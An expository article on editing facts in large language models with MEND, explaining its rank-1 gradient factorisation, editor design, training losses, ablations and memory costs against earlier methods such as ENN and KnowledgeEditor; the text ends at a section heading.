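# Editing facts in large language models with learned low-rank weight updates: MEND and the methods built on it

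## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Model editing is the practice of changing a trained language model's weights so that the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen question, while its other answers stay the same. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output, and they store whatever the model retains from its training text. Some of that information is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining the model on corrected text takes a lot of computation to fix one fact. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* that somebody would also have to find and rewrite every passage that bears on the fact. A lookup table of corrections takes little computation, but Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) argue in *Editable Neural Networks* that it fails when a user words the question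 differently. Editing methods aim for a small, quick change to the weights that carries over to other wordings.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* as a set of small trained networks that turn a single correction into a weight change. They applied it to models of up to 11 billion parameters. Their running example is the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" A model trained on text from 2019 may still answer Theresa May. The edit pair consists of the question and the desired answer, Boris Johnson. After the edit, the model should also answer Boris Johnson to the rephrasing "Who is the UK PM?", and its answer to "What team does Messi play for?" should not change.

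The harder cases fall between rephrasings and plainly unrelated questions. Mitchell's lecture *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2022) lists "Who is the UK deputy PM?" and "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" as examples. The edit should change the answer to the second question, even though it shares few words with the original, but not the answer to the first. Mitchell said the observed failures of editing occur in these in-between cases.

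### Layers, losses and gradients

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Each matrix W multiplies an input vector u to give Wu, and the model then adds a constant vector. MEND edits these matrices in the last two or three blocks.

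If an edit adds a matrix D to a layer's weight matrix W, the layer's output for an input u changes by Du. The basic difficulty of editing is that every question passes through the same W, so a change made for one question can affect the answers to all the others.

The loss measures how far the model is from the wanted answer. For an edit pair (x, y) and weights θ it is

L = −log p(y | x; θ),

which is near zero when the model gives y a probability near one. The gradient of L with respect to W is a matrix G of the same shape as W, and each entry states how fast the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, first finds δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and gets G from it. Fine-tuning means repeating the step W ← W − αG, with a small step size α, until the loss is low enough.

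### Scoring an edit

Let θ′ be the weights after the edit and N(x, y) the set of rephrasings of x with their correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues define edit success as

ES = average over (x′, y′) in N(x, y) ∪ {(x, y)} of 1[argmaxₐ p(a | x′; θ′) = y′].

The bracket equals 1 when the edited model's most probable answer is the desired one and 0 otherwise, so edit success is the model's accuracy on the edited question and its rephrasings. Drawdown is the fall in accuracy on other data or, for models that continue text, the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

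Mitchell gives an example with three questions: the original, a rephrasing of it, and an unrelated one about Messi's club. The edit should change the answer to the first two from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. If the edited model gives the new answer to both and still names the right club, edit success is 1 and drawdown is 0. If it gives the new answer only to the original wording and still names the right club, edit success is 0.5 and drawdown is 0. If it answers Boris Johnson to all three, both scores are 1.

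Later papers usually split edit success into efficacy, which is accuracy on the edited questions, and generalization, which is accuracy on their rephrasings. They also report specificity, which is accuracy on unrelated questions. The names vary, and efficacy is often called "reliability". Papers also differ in how they define locality, the aim that specificity and drawdown both measure. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) requires the edited model to repeat the original model's predictions on other inputs, right or wrong, while *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) requires it to remain accurate on them. An edit that changes one wrong answer to another on an unrelated input therefore violates only the first requirement.

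### Where the test edits come from

Research on editing needs thousands of corrections, and real ones are scarce, so most of the test edits are artificial. Three datasets recur.

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a collection of questions about named entities. De Cao and colleagues turned it into an editing dataset with 244,173 training and 27,644 validation questions. For target answers they took the runner-up candidates of BART, a 139-million-parameter question-answering model, which makes the targets plausible and often false. One edit of this type has Ursula K. Le Guin born in Addis Ababa; she was born in Berkeley, California. The falsehood does no harm to the test, since the aim is to find out whether a method can change a birthplace at all. Human paraphrases cover only 30% of the dataset. De Cao and colleagues generated the rest by machine translation into German and back, and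 threw out any paraphrase to which the unedited model gave a different answer from the one it gave to the original question.

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset of claims that a model labels true or false. To set the target label for each edit, De Cao and colleagues flipped the model's label, whereas Mitchell and colleagues chose true or false at random with equal probability. One of Mitchell and colleagues' edits teaches the model that Nepal borders France. A random target matches the model's existing label about half the time, so an unedited model would already score around 0.5, which is the baseline for their FEVER scores.

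The third dataset tests models that continue text. Mitchell and colleagues built about 68,000 edits from Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Each edit pairs a passage with a target, a 10-token continuation written by distilGPT-2, a small language model. The base model's continuation matches the target less than 1% of the time. Instead of a rephrasing, the test uses the same passage with up to half of it cut from the beginning. The 10-token targets are much longer than a place name or a single label, and methods that do well on zsRE and FEVER often do badly here.

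### Why fine-tuning on one correction falls short

Fine-tuning on the edit pair is the obvious method, and the fine-tuned model nearly always answers the edited question correctly. But the loss covers only that one question and answer, so many different weight changes lower it equally well. Some associate Boris Johnson with the office of prime minister, some make the model give his name only when the question has that exact wording, and some make his name more likely after any question.

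Zhu and colleagues measured the damage on BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model. After they trained it on T-REx, a dataset of simple facts, it answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. They then fine-tuned a single layer on 32 changed facts. The model learned about 80% of the changes, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to 0.4%, 15% or 1%, depending on which layer they trained.

Their remedy was to limit how far the weights could move, minimising the loss subject to ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ c for some small c. This helps a lot when there are few edits. In the best setting, BERT-Base learned 78% of the 32 changes and kept 43.4% accuracy on the remaining facts. But c must be large enough for the model to learn the edits and small enough to limit forgetting. With 512 changed facts, editing the best of the three layers for which they give figures taught the model 73% of the changes but left it with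 only 21% accuracy on the rest.

Limiting how far the weights move cannot fully solve the problem, because that distance is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Two matrices D of the same size count equally against the limit but can have very different effects. One may give Du = 0 for the inputs u that other questions produce, leaving those answers unchanged, while the other acts on a direction that all inputs share and shifts every answer. De Cao and colleagues tested this by training the same editor network twice, once with a limit on the distance between the old and new weights and once with a limit on the change in the model's output probabilities. Their results, in percent, appear below next to plain fine-tuning and the method of Zhu and colleagues. "Kept" is the share of other predictions that the edit left unchanged, and "rephrased" is accuracy on machine-made paraphrases.

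| Method | FEVER: success | kept | rephrased | zsRE: success | kept | rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 99.4 | 42.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 100 | 67.6 | 97.8 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, weight limit | 100 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 95.6 | 76.4 |
| Editor network, weight limit | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 46.7 | 97.2 |
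| Editor network, output limit | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.5 |

The editor network changed more than half of the model's other predictions with a weight limit, but under 2% with the output limit. For ordinary fine-tuning, the weight limit protected other answers but caused a fifth of the edits on zsRE to fail. In the table's FEVER results, fine-tuning only the first layer left other claims intact, but the edits carried over to only 42% of paraphrases. Fine-tuning every layer made the edits carry over well but disturbed 13% of other predictions.

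Limiting the change in outputs does not make fine-tuning reliable either. Mitchell and colleagues added such a penalty to fine-tuning and gave it access to the training set during editing, which a user patching a deployed model may not have. On GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 2.7 billion parameters, the penalty cut the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, but edit success fell from 0.55 to 0.40. Fine-tuning without the penalty works inconsistently across models. Its edit success was 0.87 on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, but 0.58 on the smaller T5-XL and 0.29 on distilGPT-2.

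*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning handles large sets of edits better than earlier studies had found. Those studies had trained on each edit to convergence before starting the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues returned to ordinary training, which makes repeated passes over the whole set. With 1,000 zsRE edits on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of edits that held rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and accuracy on rephrasings rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. The finding concerns interference between edits, so it does not apply to a single correction.

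### Two earlier learned editors

If the raw gradient step makes a poor edit, one can use examples of good edits to learn a better way of editing. Two methods did this before MEND, one by training the model itself and the other by training a separate network.

Sinitsin and colleagues kept gradient descent as the editing procedure and changed the model so that gradient descent would work well on it. Their editor takes gradient steps until the model prefers the wanted answer, usually within ten. During training they simulate such an edit on every batch, which turns θ into θ′, and then adjust θ to minimise

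L_base(θ) + c₁ · L_edit(θ′) + c₂ · KL(p(· | x; θ) ‖ p(· | x; θ′)).

L_base is the model's ordinary training loss. L_edit is zero if the simulated edit succeeded and positive otherwise. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probability distribution on ordinary inputs changes after the edit.

Most of the tests were on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this training cut drawdown from 1.77% to 0.86% and left the error rate at 6.3%. Putting more weight on locality cut drawdown further, to 0.65%, but raised the error rate to 7.2%. On a German–English translation model, the training reduced the loss of translation quality per edit by more than half. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

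Memory is what stopped the method at large scale. The simulated edit is itself a gradient step, θ′ = θ − α∇l(θ), where l is the loss that the edit reduces. To improve θ, training has to differentiate through that step, and by the chain rule

∂L(θ′)/∂θ = (I − α∇²l(θ)) ∇L(θ′).

The term ∇²l contains second derivatives, and computing its effect requires keeping the intermediate results of the simulated edit in memory. Mitchell and colleagues also note that the method trains all of the model's weights, even when later edits will change only the last layers, and that it keeps a second copy of the original model in memory so that training can hold the new model to the old one's predictions. They could not run the method on any of their models above 2 billion parameters with a single graphics processor. Their implementation left out some standard memory-saving techniques, so the exact size limit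 depends partly on engineering, but the second copy sets a minimum memory requirement. The method worked very well on small models, with an edit success of 0.99 on both FEVER and zsRE and 0.93 on Wikitext.

De Cao and colleagues left the model alone and trained a separate editor network, KnowledgeEditor, which is the "output limit" row in the table above. A small recurrent network takes the text of the edit as input: the question, the model's current answer and the wanted one. From its summary of that text, further small networks produce four vectors a, b, c, d and a number s between 0 and 1 for each weight matrix. The weight change is

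ΔW = s · (abᵀ ⊙ G + cdᵀ),

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The matrix abᵀ acts as a mask on the fine-tuning gradient G, and cdᵀ is an offset. Both are rank-1 matrices, meaning that two vectors determine every entry, and this keeps the editor affordable: a free choice of mask would need as many outputs as W has weights. Even so the editor had 54 million parameters for a 110-million-parameter model and 67 million for one of 139 million. The gradient matters a great deal to the result. A version without it trained about ten times more slowly on FEVER and never reached acceptable scores on zsRE.

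KnowledgeEditor fits in memory with large models, but its edits rarely succeed on them. On zsRE, Mitchell and colleagues measured an edit success of 0.98 with the 139-million-parameter BART, but only 0.03 with T5-XL and 0.04 with T5-XXL. With Wikitext edits, edit success was 0.00 on GPT-Neo and 0.01 on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Their three explanations are hypotheses, and they ran no experiment to distinguish between them. The first is that mapping the text of a question to changes in individual weights is hard to learn. The second is that KnowledgeEditor's networks only rescale the gradient and never receive it as input, so they cannot use its information about which weights matter for the edit. The third is that multiplying G by a rank-1 mask only lets the editor scale each row by one number and each column by another, whether the target is a single label or ten tokens of prose.

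The rank hypothesis fits the Wikitext results, where KnowledgeEditor scored only 0.25 even on the 82-million-parameter distilGPT-2. It explains the collapse on zsRE less well, because the answers there are not longer for T5-XXL than for BART. MEND is designed to address all three suspected problems by using the gradient itself as the editor's input, which is practical because each token's gradient factors into two vectors, u and δ.

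## How MEND splits a gradient into two vectors

A feed-forward matrix in a large language model has tens of millions of entries, and so does its gradient. A network that took the whole gradient as input and returned a weight change of the same size would need far more parameters than the model it edits. The gradient for a single token is the product of two much shorter vectors, u and δ, so MEND's editor networks take those two vectors as input instead and return two new ones.

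### The gradient for one token

Take a layer that turns an input u into an output z = Wu. Let u have m entries and z have n, so that W has n rows and m columns. (The constant vector that the layer adds afterwards makes no difference here.) Entry i of the output is

zᵢ = Wᵢ₁u₁ + Wᵢ₂u₂ + … + Wᵢₘuₘ.

The weight Wᵢⱼ occurs in zᵢ and in no other output entry, and there it multiplies uⱼ. If Wᵢⱼ rises by a small amount ε, then zᵢ rises by εuⱼ and the rest of z stays the same. By definition, δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

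∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ) = δᵢuⱼ.

For the whole matrix this gives

G = δuᵀ,

which is an outer product and therefore a rank-1 matrix. Mitchell and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. It involves no approximation, and it holds whatever the rest of the model does with z.

Suppose u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1). The first row of G is 3 times u, or (3, 6), and the second row is −1 times u, or (−1, −2). Now take a fine-tuning step, W ← W − αG, and feed the layer some other input u′. Its output changes by

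−αGu′ = −αδ(u · u′),

where u · u′ is the dot product. For the edited token itself, u · u = 5, so the output moves by −5αδ, which lowers the loss. For u′ = (2, −1) the dot product is zero and the output does not change at all. For u′ = (4, −3) it is −2, and the output moves by 2αδ, in the opposite direction to the edited token's. So u determines which other inputs the edit affects and how strongly, while δ determines the direction in which their outputs move. An editor that could adjust both vectors would have some control over side effects as well as over the edit itself.

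The reduction grows with the size of the matrix. According to the model card *GPT-J 6B*, GPT-J represents each token with 4,096 numbers and widens that to 16,384 inside the feed-forward part. A matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 has about 67 million entries, but its one-token gradient is fully determined by 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, about 3,300 times fewer. Obtaining these numbers takes no extra computation, because the forward pass produces u and the backward pass produces δ before backpropagation multiplies them to form the gradient.

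### Edits with several tokens

An edit pair contains more than one token. Since W acts on each token separately, the gradient is a sum with one term per token:

G = Σₜ δₜuₜᵀ.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens*, a study of what gradients contain, that the rank of this sum is at most the number of tokens. The rank is lower only if some of the vectors u, or some of the vectors δ, are linear combinations of the others. In the last layer, the rank is one. Katz and colleagues compute the loss from a single predicted token, and no attention step after the last feed-forward part carries information between tokens. The outputs for earlier tokens therefore cannot affect the prediction, and their δ is zero.

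The exception matters for MEND, which edits the last two or three blocks. In the final block of a GPT-style model, only the positions that predict the target contribute to the gradient, and a Wikitext edit has ten of these. In earlier blocks, every token of the passage can contribute. For ten tokens, the vectors for one GPT-J matrix contain 204,800 numbers, about 0.3% as many as the full gradient.

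Katz and colleagues also worked out what the two vectors represent. At the top of the model, the gradient is a weighted sum of token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words. The target token has weight p − 1, where p is the probability the model currently gives it, and every other token is weighted by its own probability. When p is low, the target's weight is close to −1 and dominates the sum. A gradient step subtracts this vector, which pushes the layer's output towards the target token. Because each block adds its output to its input, the same vector also reaches earlier blocks during the backward pass.

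In the second feed-forward matrix, δ largely reflects the target answer, and in the first, u is the model's representation of the question. For example, Katz and colleagues edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". When they translated the vectors into words, u at the first matrix came out as "team", and the gradient of the second matrix shifted the layer's output towards the embedding of "Paris". This fits Mitchell and colleagues' suspicion that not having the gradient as an input hurts KnowledgeEditor's performance.

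### How many parameters the factors save

Mitchell and colleagues count an editor's parameters for a d × d matrix, and note that d is around 10,000 in some models. The simplest learned editor would be a linear map, with one parameter for each pair of input and output numbers. The table compares four designs. For designs with a rank r, the last column uses r = 1,920, the value Mitchell (2022) set in *MEND*, the method's published code.

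| Editor | Parameters | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the full gradient to a full weight change | d⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Linear map from the full gradient to a rank-1 weight change | 2d³ | 2 × 10¹² |
| The same map, restricted to rank r | r(d² + 2d) | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| MEND: two low-rank layers on u and δ joined | about 8dr | 1.5 × 10⁸ |

MEND's parameter count depends on the length of its input, which is u and δ joined end to end, a vector with 2d entries. Each of the editor's two layers multiplies this vector by a matrix with r rows and 2d columns, then by one with 2d rows and r columns. Each layer therefore has 4dr parameters, for a total of 8dr, plus a few vectors of length 2d. The restricted linear map is impractical for any useful r because it still takes all d² entries of the gradient as input. For d = 10,000, it would need 100 million parameters even with r = 1, compared with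 80,000 for MEND's two layers.

Mitchell and colleagues give two growth rates for the editor that appear to conflict. In their text, the number of parameters grows linearly with d, but in their table of ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), it grows with (m + n)², which is quadratic. The difference is due to r. The editor grows linearly if r stays fixed as models grow, and quadratically if r grows in proportion to the model.

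The code fixes r at 1,920, which does not reduce the parameter count for the two small models in the ablations. For those models, m + n = 768 + 3,072 = 3,840, so the two thin matrices in each layer have 2 × 3,840 × 1,920 = 3,840² entries in total, as many as one full square matrix. For GPT-J, m + n is 20,480, and the same r reduces the count by a factor of about 5.3.

With these settings, the editor for GPT-J has about 315 million parameters. That is 5% of the model's six billion, but more than three quarters of the 403 million weights in the six matrices it edits.

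### Inside the editor

MEND starts an edit with an ordinary forward and backward pass on the edit pair. For each matrix it will change, it keeps u and δ for every token where both vectors are nonzero.

The entries of u and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, which slows training and makes the edits worse. The editor therefore normalises each entry by subtracting that entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the edits in the training set. Mitchell's code collects these statistics while the editor trains and then holds them fixed, whereas some later methods keep updating them as edits arrive.

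The editor then joins the two normalised vectors into one vector q, with m + n entries, and passes it through two blocks:

h = q + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁q + b) + o₁)

g(q) = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂).

Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. V₁ compresses q to r numbers, and U₁ expands them back to m + n. The vector b is a learned constant, s₁ rescales the result entry by entry, and o₁ shifts it. The block then adds this correction to its input (a residual connection). The second block does the same to h.

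MEND trains one editor network for each matrix shape. Matrices of the same shape share the network, including its U, V and b, and only the scales s and offsets o differ from matrix to matrix. The feed-forward part of a transformer block has one matrix that widens the vector and one that narrows it, so two editor networks are enough however many blocks MEND edits. In GPT-J, MEND edits the last three blocks, so each network serves three matrices. In the code, matrices that share a network also share the normalisation statistics.

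Finally, the editor splits g(q) back into two vectors. The first m entries become ũ, a replacement for u, and the other n become δ̃, a replacement for δ. MEND does this for each token separately, adds up the outer products, and changes the weights by

W ← W − α Σₜ δ̃ₜũₜᵀ.

MEND learns one scalar step size α for each edited matrix, together with the editor's parameters, using a loss that rewards successful edits and penalises changes to unrelated answers. The editor processes each token's u and δ separately. Comparing tokens is less necessary at this stage because attention has already mixed information from the surrounding text into each u and δ.

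To illustrate what such a network can achieve in the small example, suppose that, leaving normalisation aside, a trained editor turns u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1) into ũ = (1.5, 2) and δ̃ = (3, 0). The matrix δ̃ũᵀ then has the rows (4.5, 6) and (0, 0). The plain gradient step pushed the output for the input (4, −3) the wrong way, but this input has a dot product of zero with ũ, so the edit does not change its output. Because the matrix's second row is zero, the second output entry no longer changes for any input. The edited token's dot product with ũ is 5.5, so its first output entry still changes by −16.5α.

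In this example the editor only raised entries (1 to 1.5, and −1 to 0). ReLU never outputs a negative number, so each block can only add to an entry of q. The editor can therefore cancel a negative entry but cannot shrink a positive one. Mitchell and colleagues tested no other activation function in their ablations, so their results don't show whether this restriction does any harm.

Later editors have kept most of this design. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, use the same two blocks and rank of 1,920 for MALMEN but change how the effects of many edits combine. *HiEdit* (2026) adds a second network that chooses which layers to edit for each correction, but its editor networks still join the two vectors, transform them and split the result. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026)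 applies the design to models that take images as well as text, and keeps the shared low-rank matrices, the scales and the offsets. Some of those models, such as Gemma 3, have a third feed-forward matrix that acts as a gate, which this editor does not change.

### Why the editor starts as the identity

Before training, U₁, U₂, the constant b and the offsets are all zero, while V₁ and V₂ hold random numbers. Both corrections are therefore zero and g(q) = q, so the untrained editor returns its input unchanged. Its first update is an ordinary fine-tuning step, except that it uses the normalised vectors in place of u and δ.

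Mitchell and colleagues start the editor as the identity because the fine-tuning gradient is already a useful, if crude, edit. The editor then only has to learn how to improve on the gradient. If it started with random weights, it would return two vectors that have little to do with the correction, and it would first have to learn to produce something like the gradient.

V cannot start at zero as well, because the training signal for U depends on Vq and the signal for V depends on U, so neither would ever change. With V random, U starts to change at the first training step, and V follows once U is no longer zero. ReLU would also block training, because its input is exactly zero at the start and standard software takes its slope there to be zero. Mitchell's code instead uses a clamping function that gives the same output but has a non-zero slope at that point.

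### Three meanings of "low rank"

Descriptions of MEND use "low rank" for the gradient, the editor's weights and the finished update. The one-token gradient has rank 1, which follows from how a matrix multiplies a vector. The editor's weights, the products U₁V₁ and U₂V₂, have rank at most r because Mitchell and colleagues chose to store them as thin matrices, though r is 1,920, which is not especially low.

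MEND's final update is the sum of one rank-1 matrix per token, so its rank can reach the number of tokens in the edit. Mitchell and colleagues put the rank in the tens, or even around a hundred, depending on the task. They contrast this with KnowledgeEditor's rank-1 mask and offset, though KnowledgeEditor's whole update can have a higher rank, because scaling the rows and columns of G can leave its rank unchanged. The more important difference may be that KnowledgeEditor applies its mask after backpropagation has summed the gradient over tokens, so it treats two tokens that affect the same rows and columns the same way. MEND changes each token's vectors before the sum, so it can strengthen one token's contribution while canceling part of another's.

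MEND's update has the same form as a LoRA adapter. LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, writes the weight change as a product BA of two thin matrices and trains B and A by gradient descent. In MEND's update, the columns of B are the vectors δ̃ and the rows of A are the vectors ũ. Tan and colleagues compute the update as this product, so they don't need to store a separate full-size matrix for every token.

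A LoRA user fixes the rank in advance, while the rank of a MEND update depends on the edit and is at most the number of tokens in it. LoRA also needs many training steps to find B and A, while MEND gets its vectors from one pass through a network it has already trained. Katz and colleagues similarly note that LoRA constrains the rank of what fine-tuning learns, whereas the gradient of a short prompt already has low rank.

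### What happens without each component

Mitchell and colleagues trained versions of MEND with one component removed or changed and tested them with Wikitext edits on distilGPT-2 and zsRE edits on BART.

| Version | Wikitext: edit success | drawdown | zsRE: edit success | drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MEND | 0.86 | 0.225 | > 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Separate editor for each matrix | 0.86 | 0.195 | > 0.99 | 0.001 |
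| No input normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| No identity initialisation | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 | < 0.001 |
| Changes u only | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Changes δ only | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Changes only the shorter vector | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

The versions score similarly on zsRE, where even the worst reaches 0.94, but differ widely on the longer Wikitext targets. There, removing normalisation cuts edit success from 0.86 to 0.02, barely above what the unedited model would score, and still raises perplexity more than the full method does. Removing identity initialisation cuts edit success to 0.27, close to the 0.29 that plain fine-tuning scored on the same model. Removing either component also made training take about ten times as long.

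The 0.27 may exaggerate the importance of the starting point. In Mitchell's code, the option that turns off identity initialisation also removes the residual connections. The editor then outputs the result of the clamping function, which is never negative. If ũ and δ̃ have no negative entries, neither does δ̃ũᵀ, so an edit cannot increase some weights in a matrix while decreasing others, whatever the starting point. If Mitchell and colleagues used this option for the published ablation, the result reflects the loss of the residual connections as well as the random start. A cleaner test would keep the connections and randomise only U.

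Sharing editor networks between matrices reduces the editor for GPT-J from about 940 million parameters to 315 million. It does not change edit success, and its only visible drawback is a slightly larger rise in perplexity.

The last three versions in the table transform one vector and only normalise the other. Their networks also take only that one vector as input, so they have less information as well as less control over the update. On Wikitext, changing δ alone works better than changing u alone. The version that changes only the shorter vector adjusts u in the first feed-forward matrix and δ in the second. Its edit success is 0.80, and on GPT-J it would need only a fifth of the full editor's parameters.

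Mitchell and colleagues consider this lightest version competitive and think it suggests that MEND could scale to models with more than 100 billion parameters, where m + n approaches 100,000 but the shorter vector's length stays near 10,000. The version's edit success supports their view better than its drawdown does, because it raises perplexity by 0.593, more than two and a half times as much as the full method. They ran all their experiments with a single random seed, so a gap as small as that between 0.80 and 0.86 could partly reflect chance.

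Mitchell and colleagues also tested which matrices to edit. The factorisation G = δuᵀ holds for any matrix that multiplies a vector, so MEND can edit attention matrices as easily as feed-forward ones. But editing attention matrices instead lowered edit success on all four large models, from 0.81 to 0.73 on GPT-Neo, from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J, from 0.88 to 0.63 on T5-XL and from 0.89 to 0.78 on T5-XXL. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the feed-forward parts of later blocks store high-level concepts. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the feed-forward matrices hold most of a model's parameters and so give an editor more to change.

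## Training the editor and its results on single edits

In each training trial, a MEND editor changes the model's weights, and the edited model then answers a rephrasing of the edited question and an unrelated question. Training adjusts the editor to improve both results. Mitchell and colleagues call the edit the inner loop and the test on these two questions the outer loop.

### One training step

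Each step uses an edit pair (x, y), a rephrasing x′ with the same answer, and an unrelated input z. In one example from zsRE, the edit pair is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" and "South America". The rephrasing is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the unrelated question asks which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to (the answer is EastEnders). The step then runs as follows:

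1. Run the unedited model forwards and backwards on the edit pair to get u and δ.
2. Pass these vectors through the editor and apply its update, which gives the new weights W′.
3. Run the edited model on the rephrasing and compute the edit loss, Lₑ = −log p(y | x′; θ′).
4. Run the original and the edited model on z and compute the locality loss, L_loc = KL(p(· | z; θ) ‖ p(· | z; θ′)).
5. Adjust the editor's parameters and the step sizes α to lower L = 0.1 Lₑ + L_loc, and discard the new weights.

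The model's own weights θ never change during training. Each training step starts from these same weights, so the editor is trained only on edits to an unedited model.

The edit loss is computed on a rephrasing of the edited question, not on the question itself. An editor therefore gets a high loss if the model gives the new answer only to the original wording, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such check.

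The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to answers that p considers likely. Suppose the original model gives Barcelona a probability of 0.8 and Paris Saint-Germain 0.2 when asked about Messi's club, and an edit about the prime minister shifts both to 0.5. The divergence is then 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. The most probable answer may not have changed, but the loss still registers the shift.

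The edit loss is multiplied by 0.1, which limits how much disturbance of this kind an edit can cause and still lower the total loss. If the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 0.001, the edit loss is 6.9 and adds 0.69 to the total. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the total by 0.62, which outweighs the 0.19 in the Messi example. Raising it from 0.5 to nearly 1 lowers the total by only another 0.07, which is less than 0.19. Training therefore favours edits that make the new answer the most likely one, but not edits that push its probability close to 1 if that disturbs other answers this much.

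Mitchell and colleagues used the same weight for every model and dataset, and trained the editor with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. In Mitchell's code, each step uses one edit and one unrelated input, and the editor's parameters are updated every ten steps. Training stops when the loss on 500 validation examples has not fallen for 20,000 steps, or after 500,000 steps. *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers* (Mishra, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) reports that MEND took 55,000 steps on FEVER.

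### Why first-order gradients are enough

Editable Neural Networks (ENN), the method of Sinitsin and colleagues, needs second derivatives because it trains the same weights θ that determine the edit's gradient. MEND keeps θ fixed, and the vectors u and δ depend on θ and the edit pair but not on the editor's parameters φ, so they can be treated as constants when training φ.

The loss depends on φ only through the new weights. For a single edited matrix, let H be the gradient of L with respect to W′. The chain rule then gives

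∂L/∂φ = −α Σₜ ∂(δ̃ₜᵀ H ũₜ)/∂φ,

with H held constant. H is an ordinary gradient of the edited model, and the rest is ordinary backpropagation through the small editor. A training step therefore needs one backward pass through the unedited model to obtain u and δ, and another through the edited model and into the editor. Mitchell's code explicitly cuts u and δ off from the second pass. This loses nothing, since no trainable parameter lies behind them.

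### The locality loss for long outputs

Mitchell and colleagues compute the KL divergence exactly for FEVER because each claim has only two possible labels. For a question-answering model, the exact computation would sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token answers alone.

They therefore compare the two models one token at a time along a known answer. For an unrelated question z whose reference answer has k tokens y₁, …, yₖ, the approximation is

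(1/k) Σᵢ KL(p(· | z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁; θ) ‖ p(· | z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁; θ′)).

Each term compares the full distributions over the next token, given the question and the correct tokens so far. For Wikitext, the average is over every token of an unrelated passage.

A more principled estimate would sample answers from the original model and compare the distributions at each token of those answers. Mitchell and colleagues used the dataset's answers because this takes less computation and is easier to implement, and they argue that a model's outputs should resemble its training data. This assumption fits some models less well than others. T5-small, for example, answers only about 25% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. When the model's own answer differs from the reference, the approximation still compares the distributions for the first token, but it does not check the rest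 of the answer the model would have given.

### Time and memory

Mitchell and colleagues trained each editor on a single graphics processor in less than a day, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. They used an NVIDIA RTX Titan and an A40, which has 48 GB of memory. The 11 billion weights of T5-XXL take up 44 GB in the usual 32-bit format, which leaves almost no room for anything else. For this model they switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that reduces the weights to 22 GB.

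ENN needs much more memory than MEND because it trains every weight in the model and keeps a copy of the original. Training one weight with Adam in 32-bit precision takes 16 bytes: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages. The copy adds four more, so ENN needs roughly 56 GB for T5-XL and 120 GB for GPT-J. MEND needs four bytes for each of the model's frozen weights and 16 for each of the editor's weights, which comes to about 29 GB for GPT-J and its 315-million-parameter editor. These estimates exclude intermediate results and, for MEND, the temporary gradients of each edit.

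The count is consistent with ENN's failure to run on the larger models. Mitchell and colleagues could not halve ENN's memory requirements by using a 16-bit format, because training became numerically unstable. ENN has the advantage of adding no parameters to the model, but it changes the model's predictions before any edit is made, whereas a MEND editor leaves them unchanged until the first edit.

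### Edit success on large and small models

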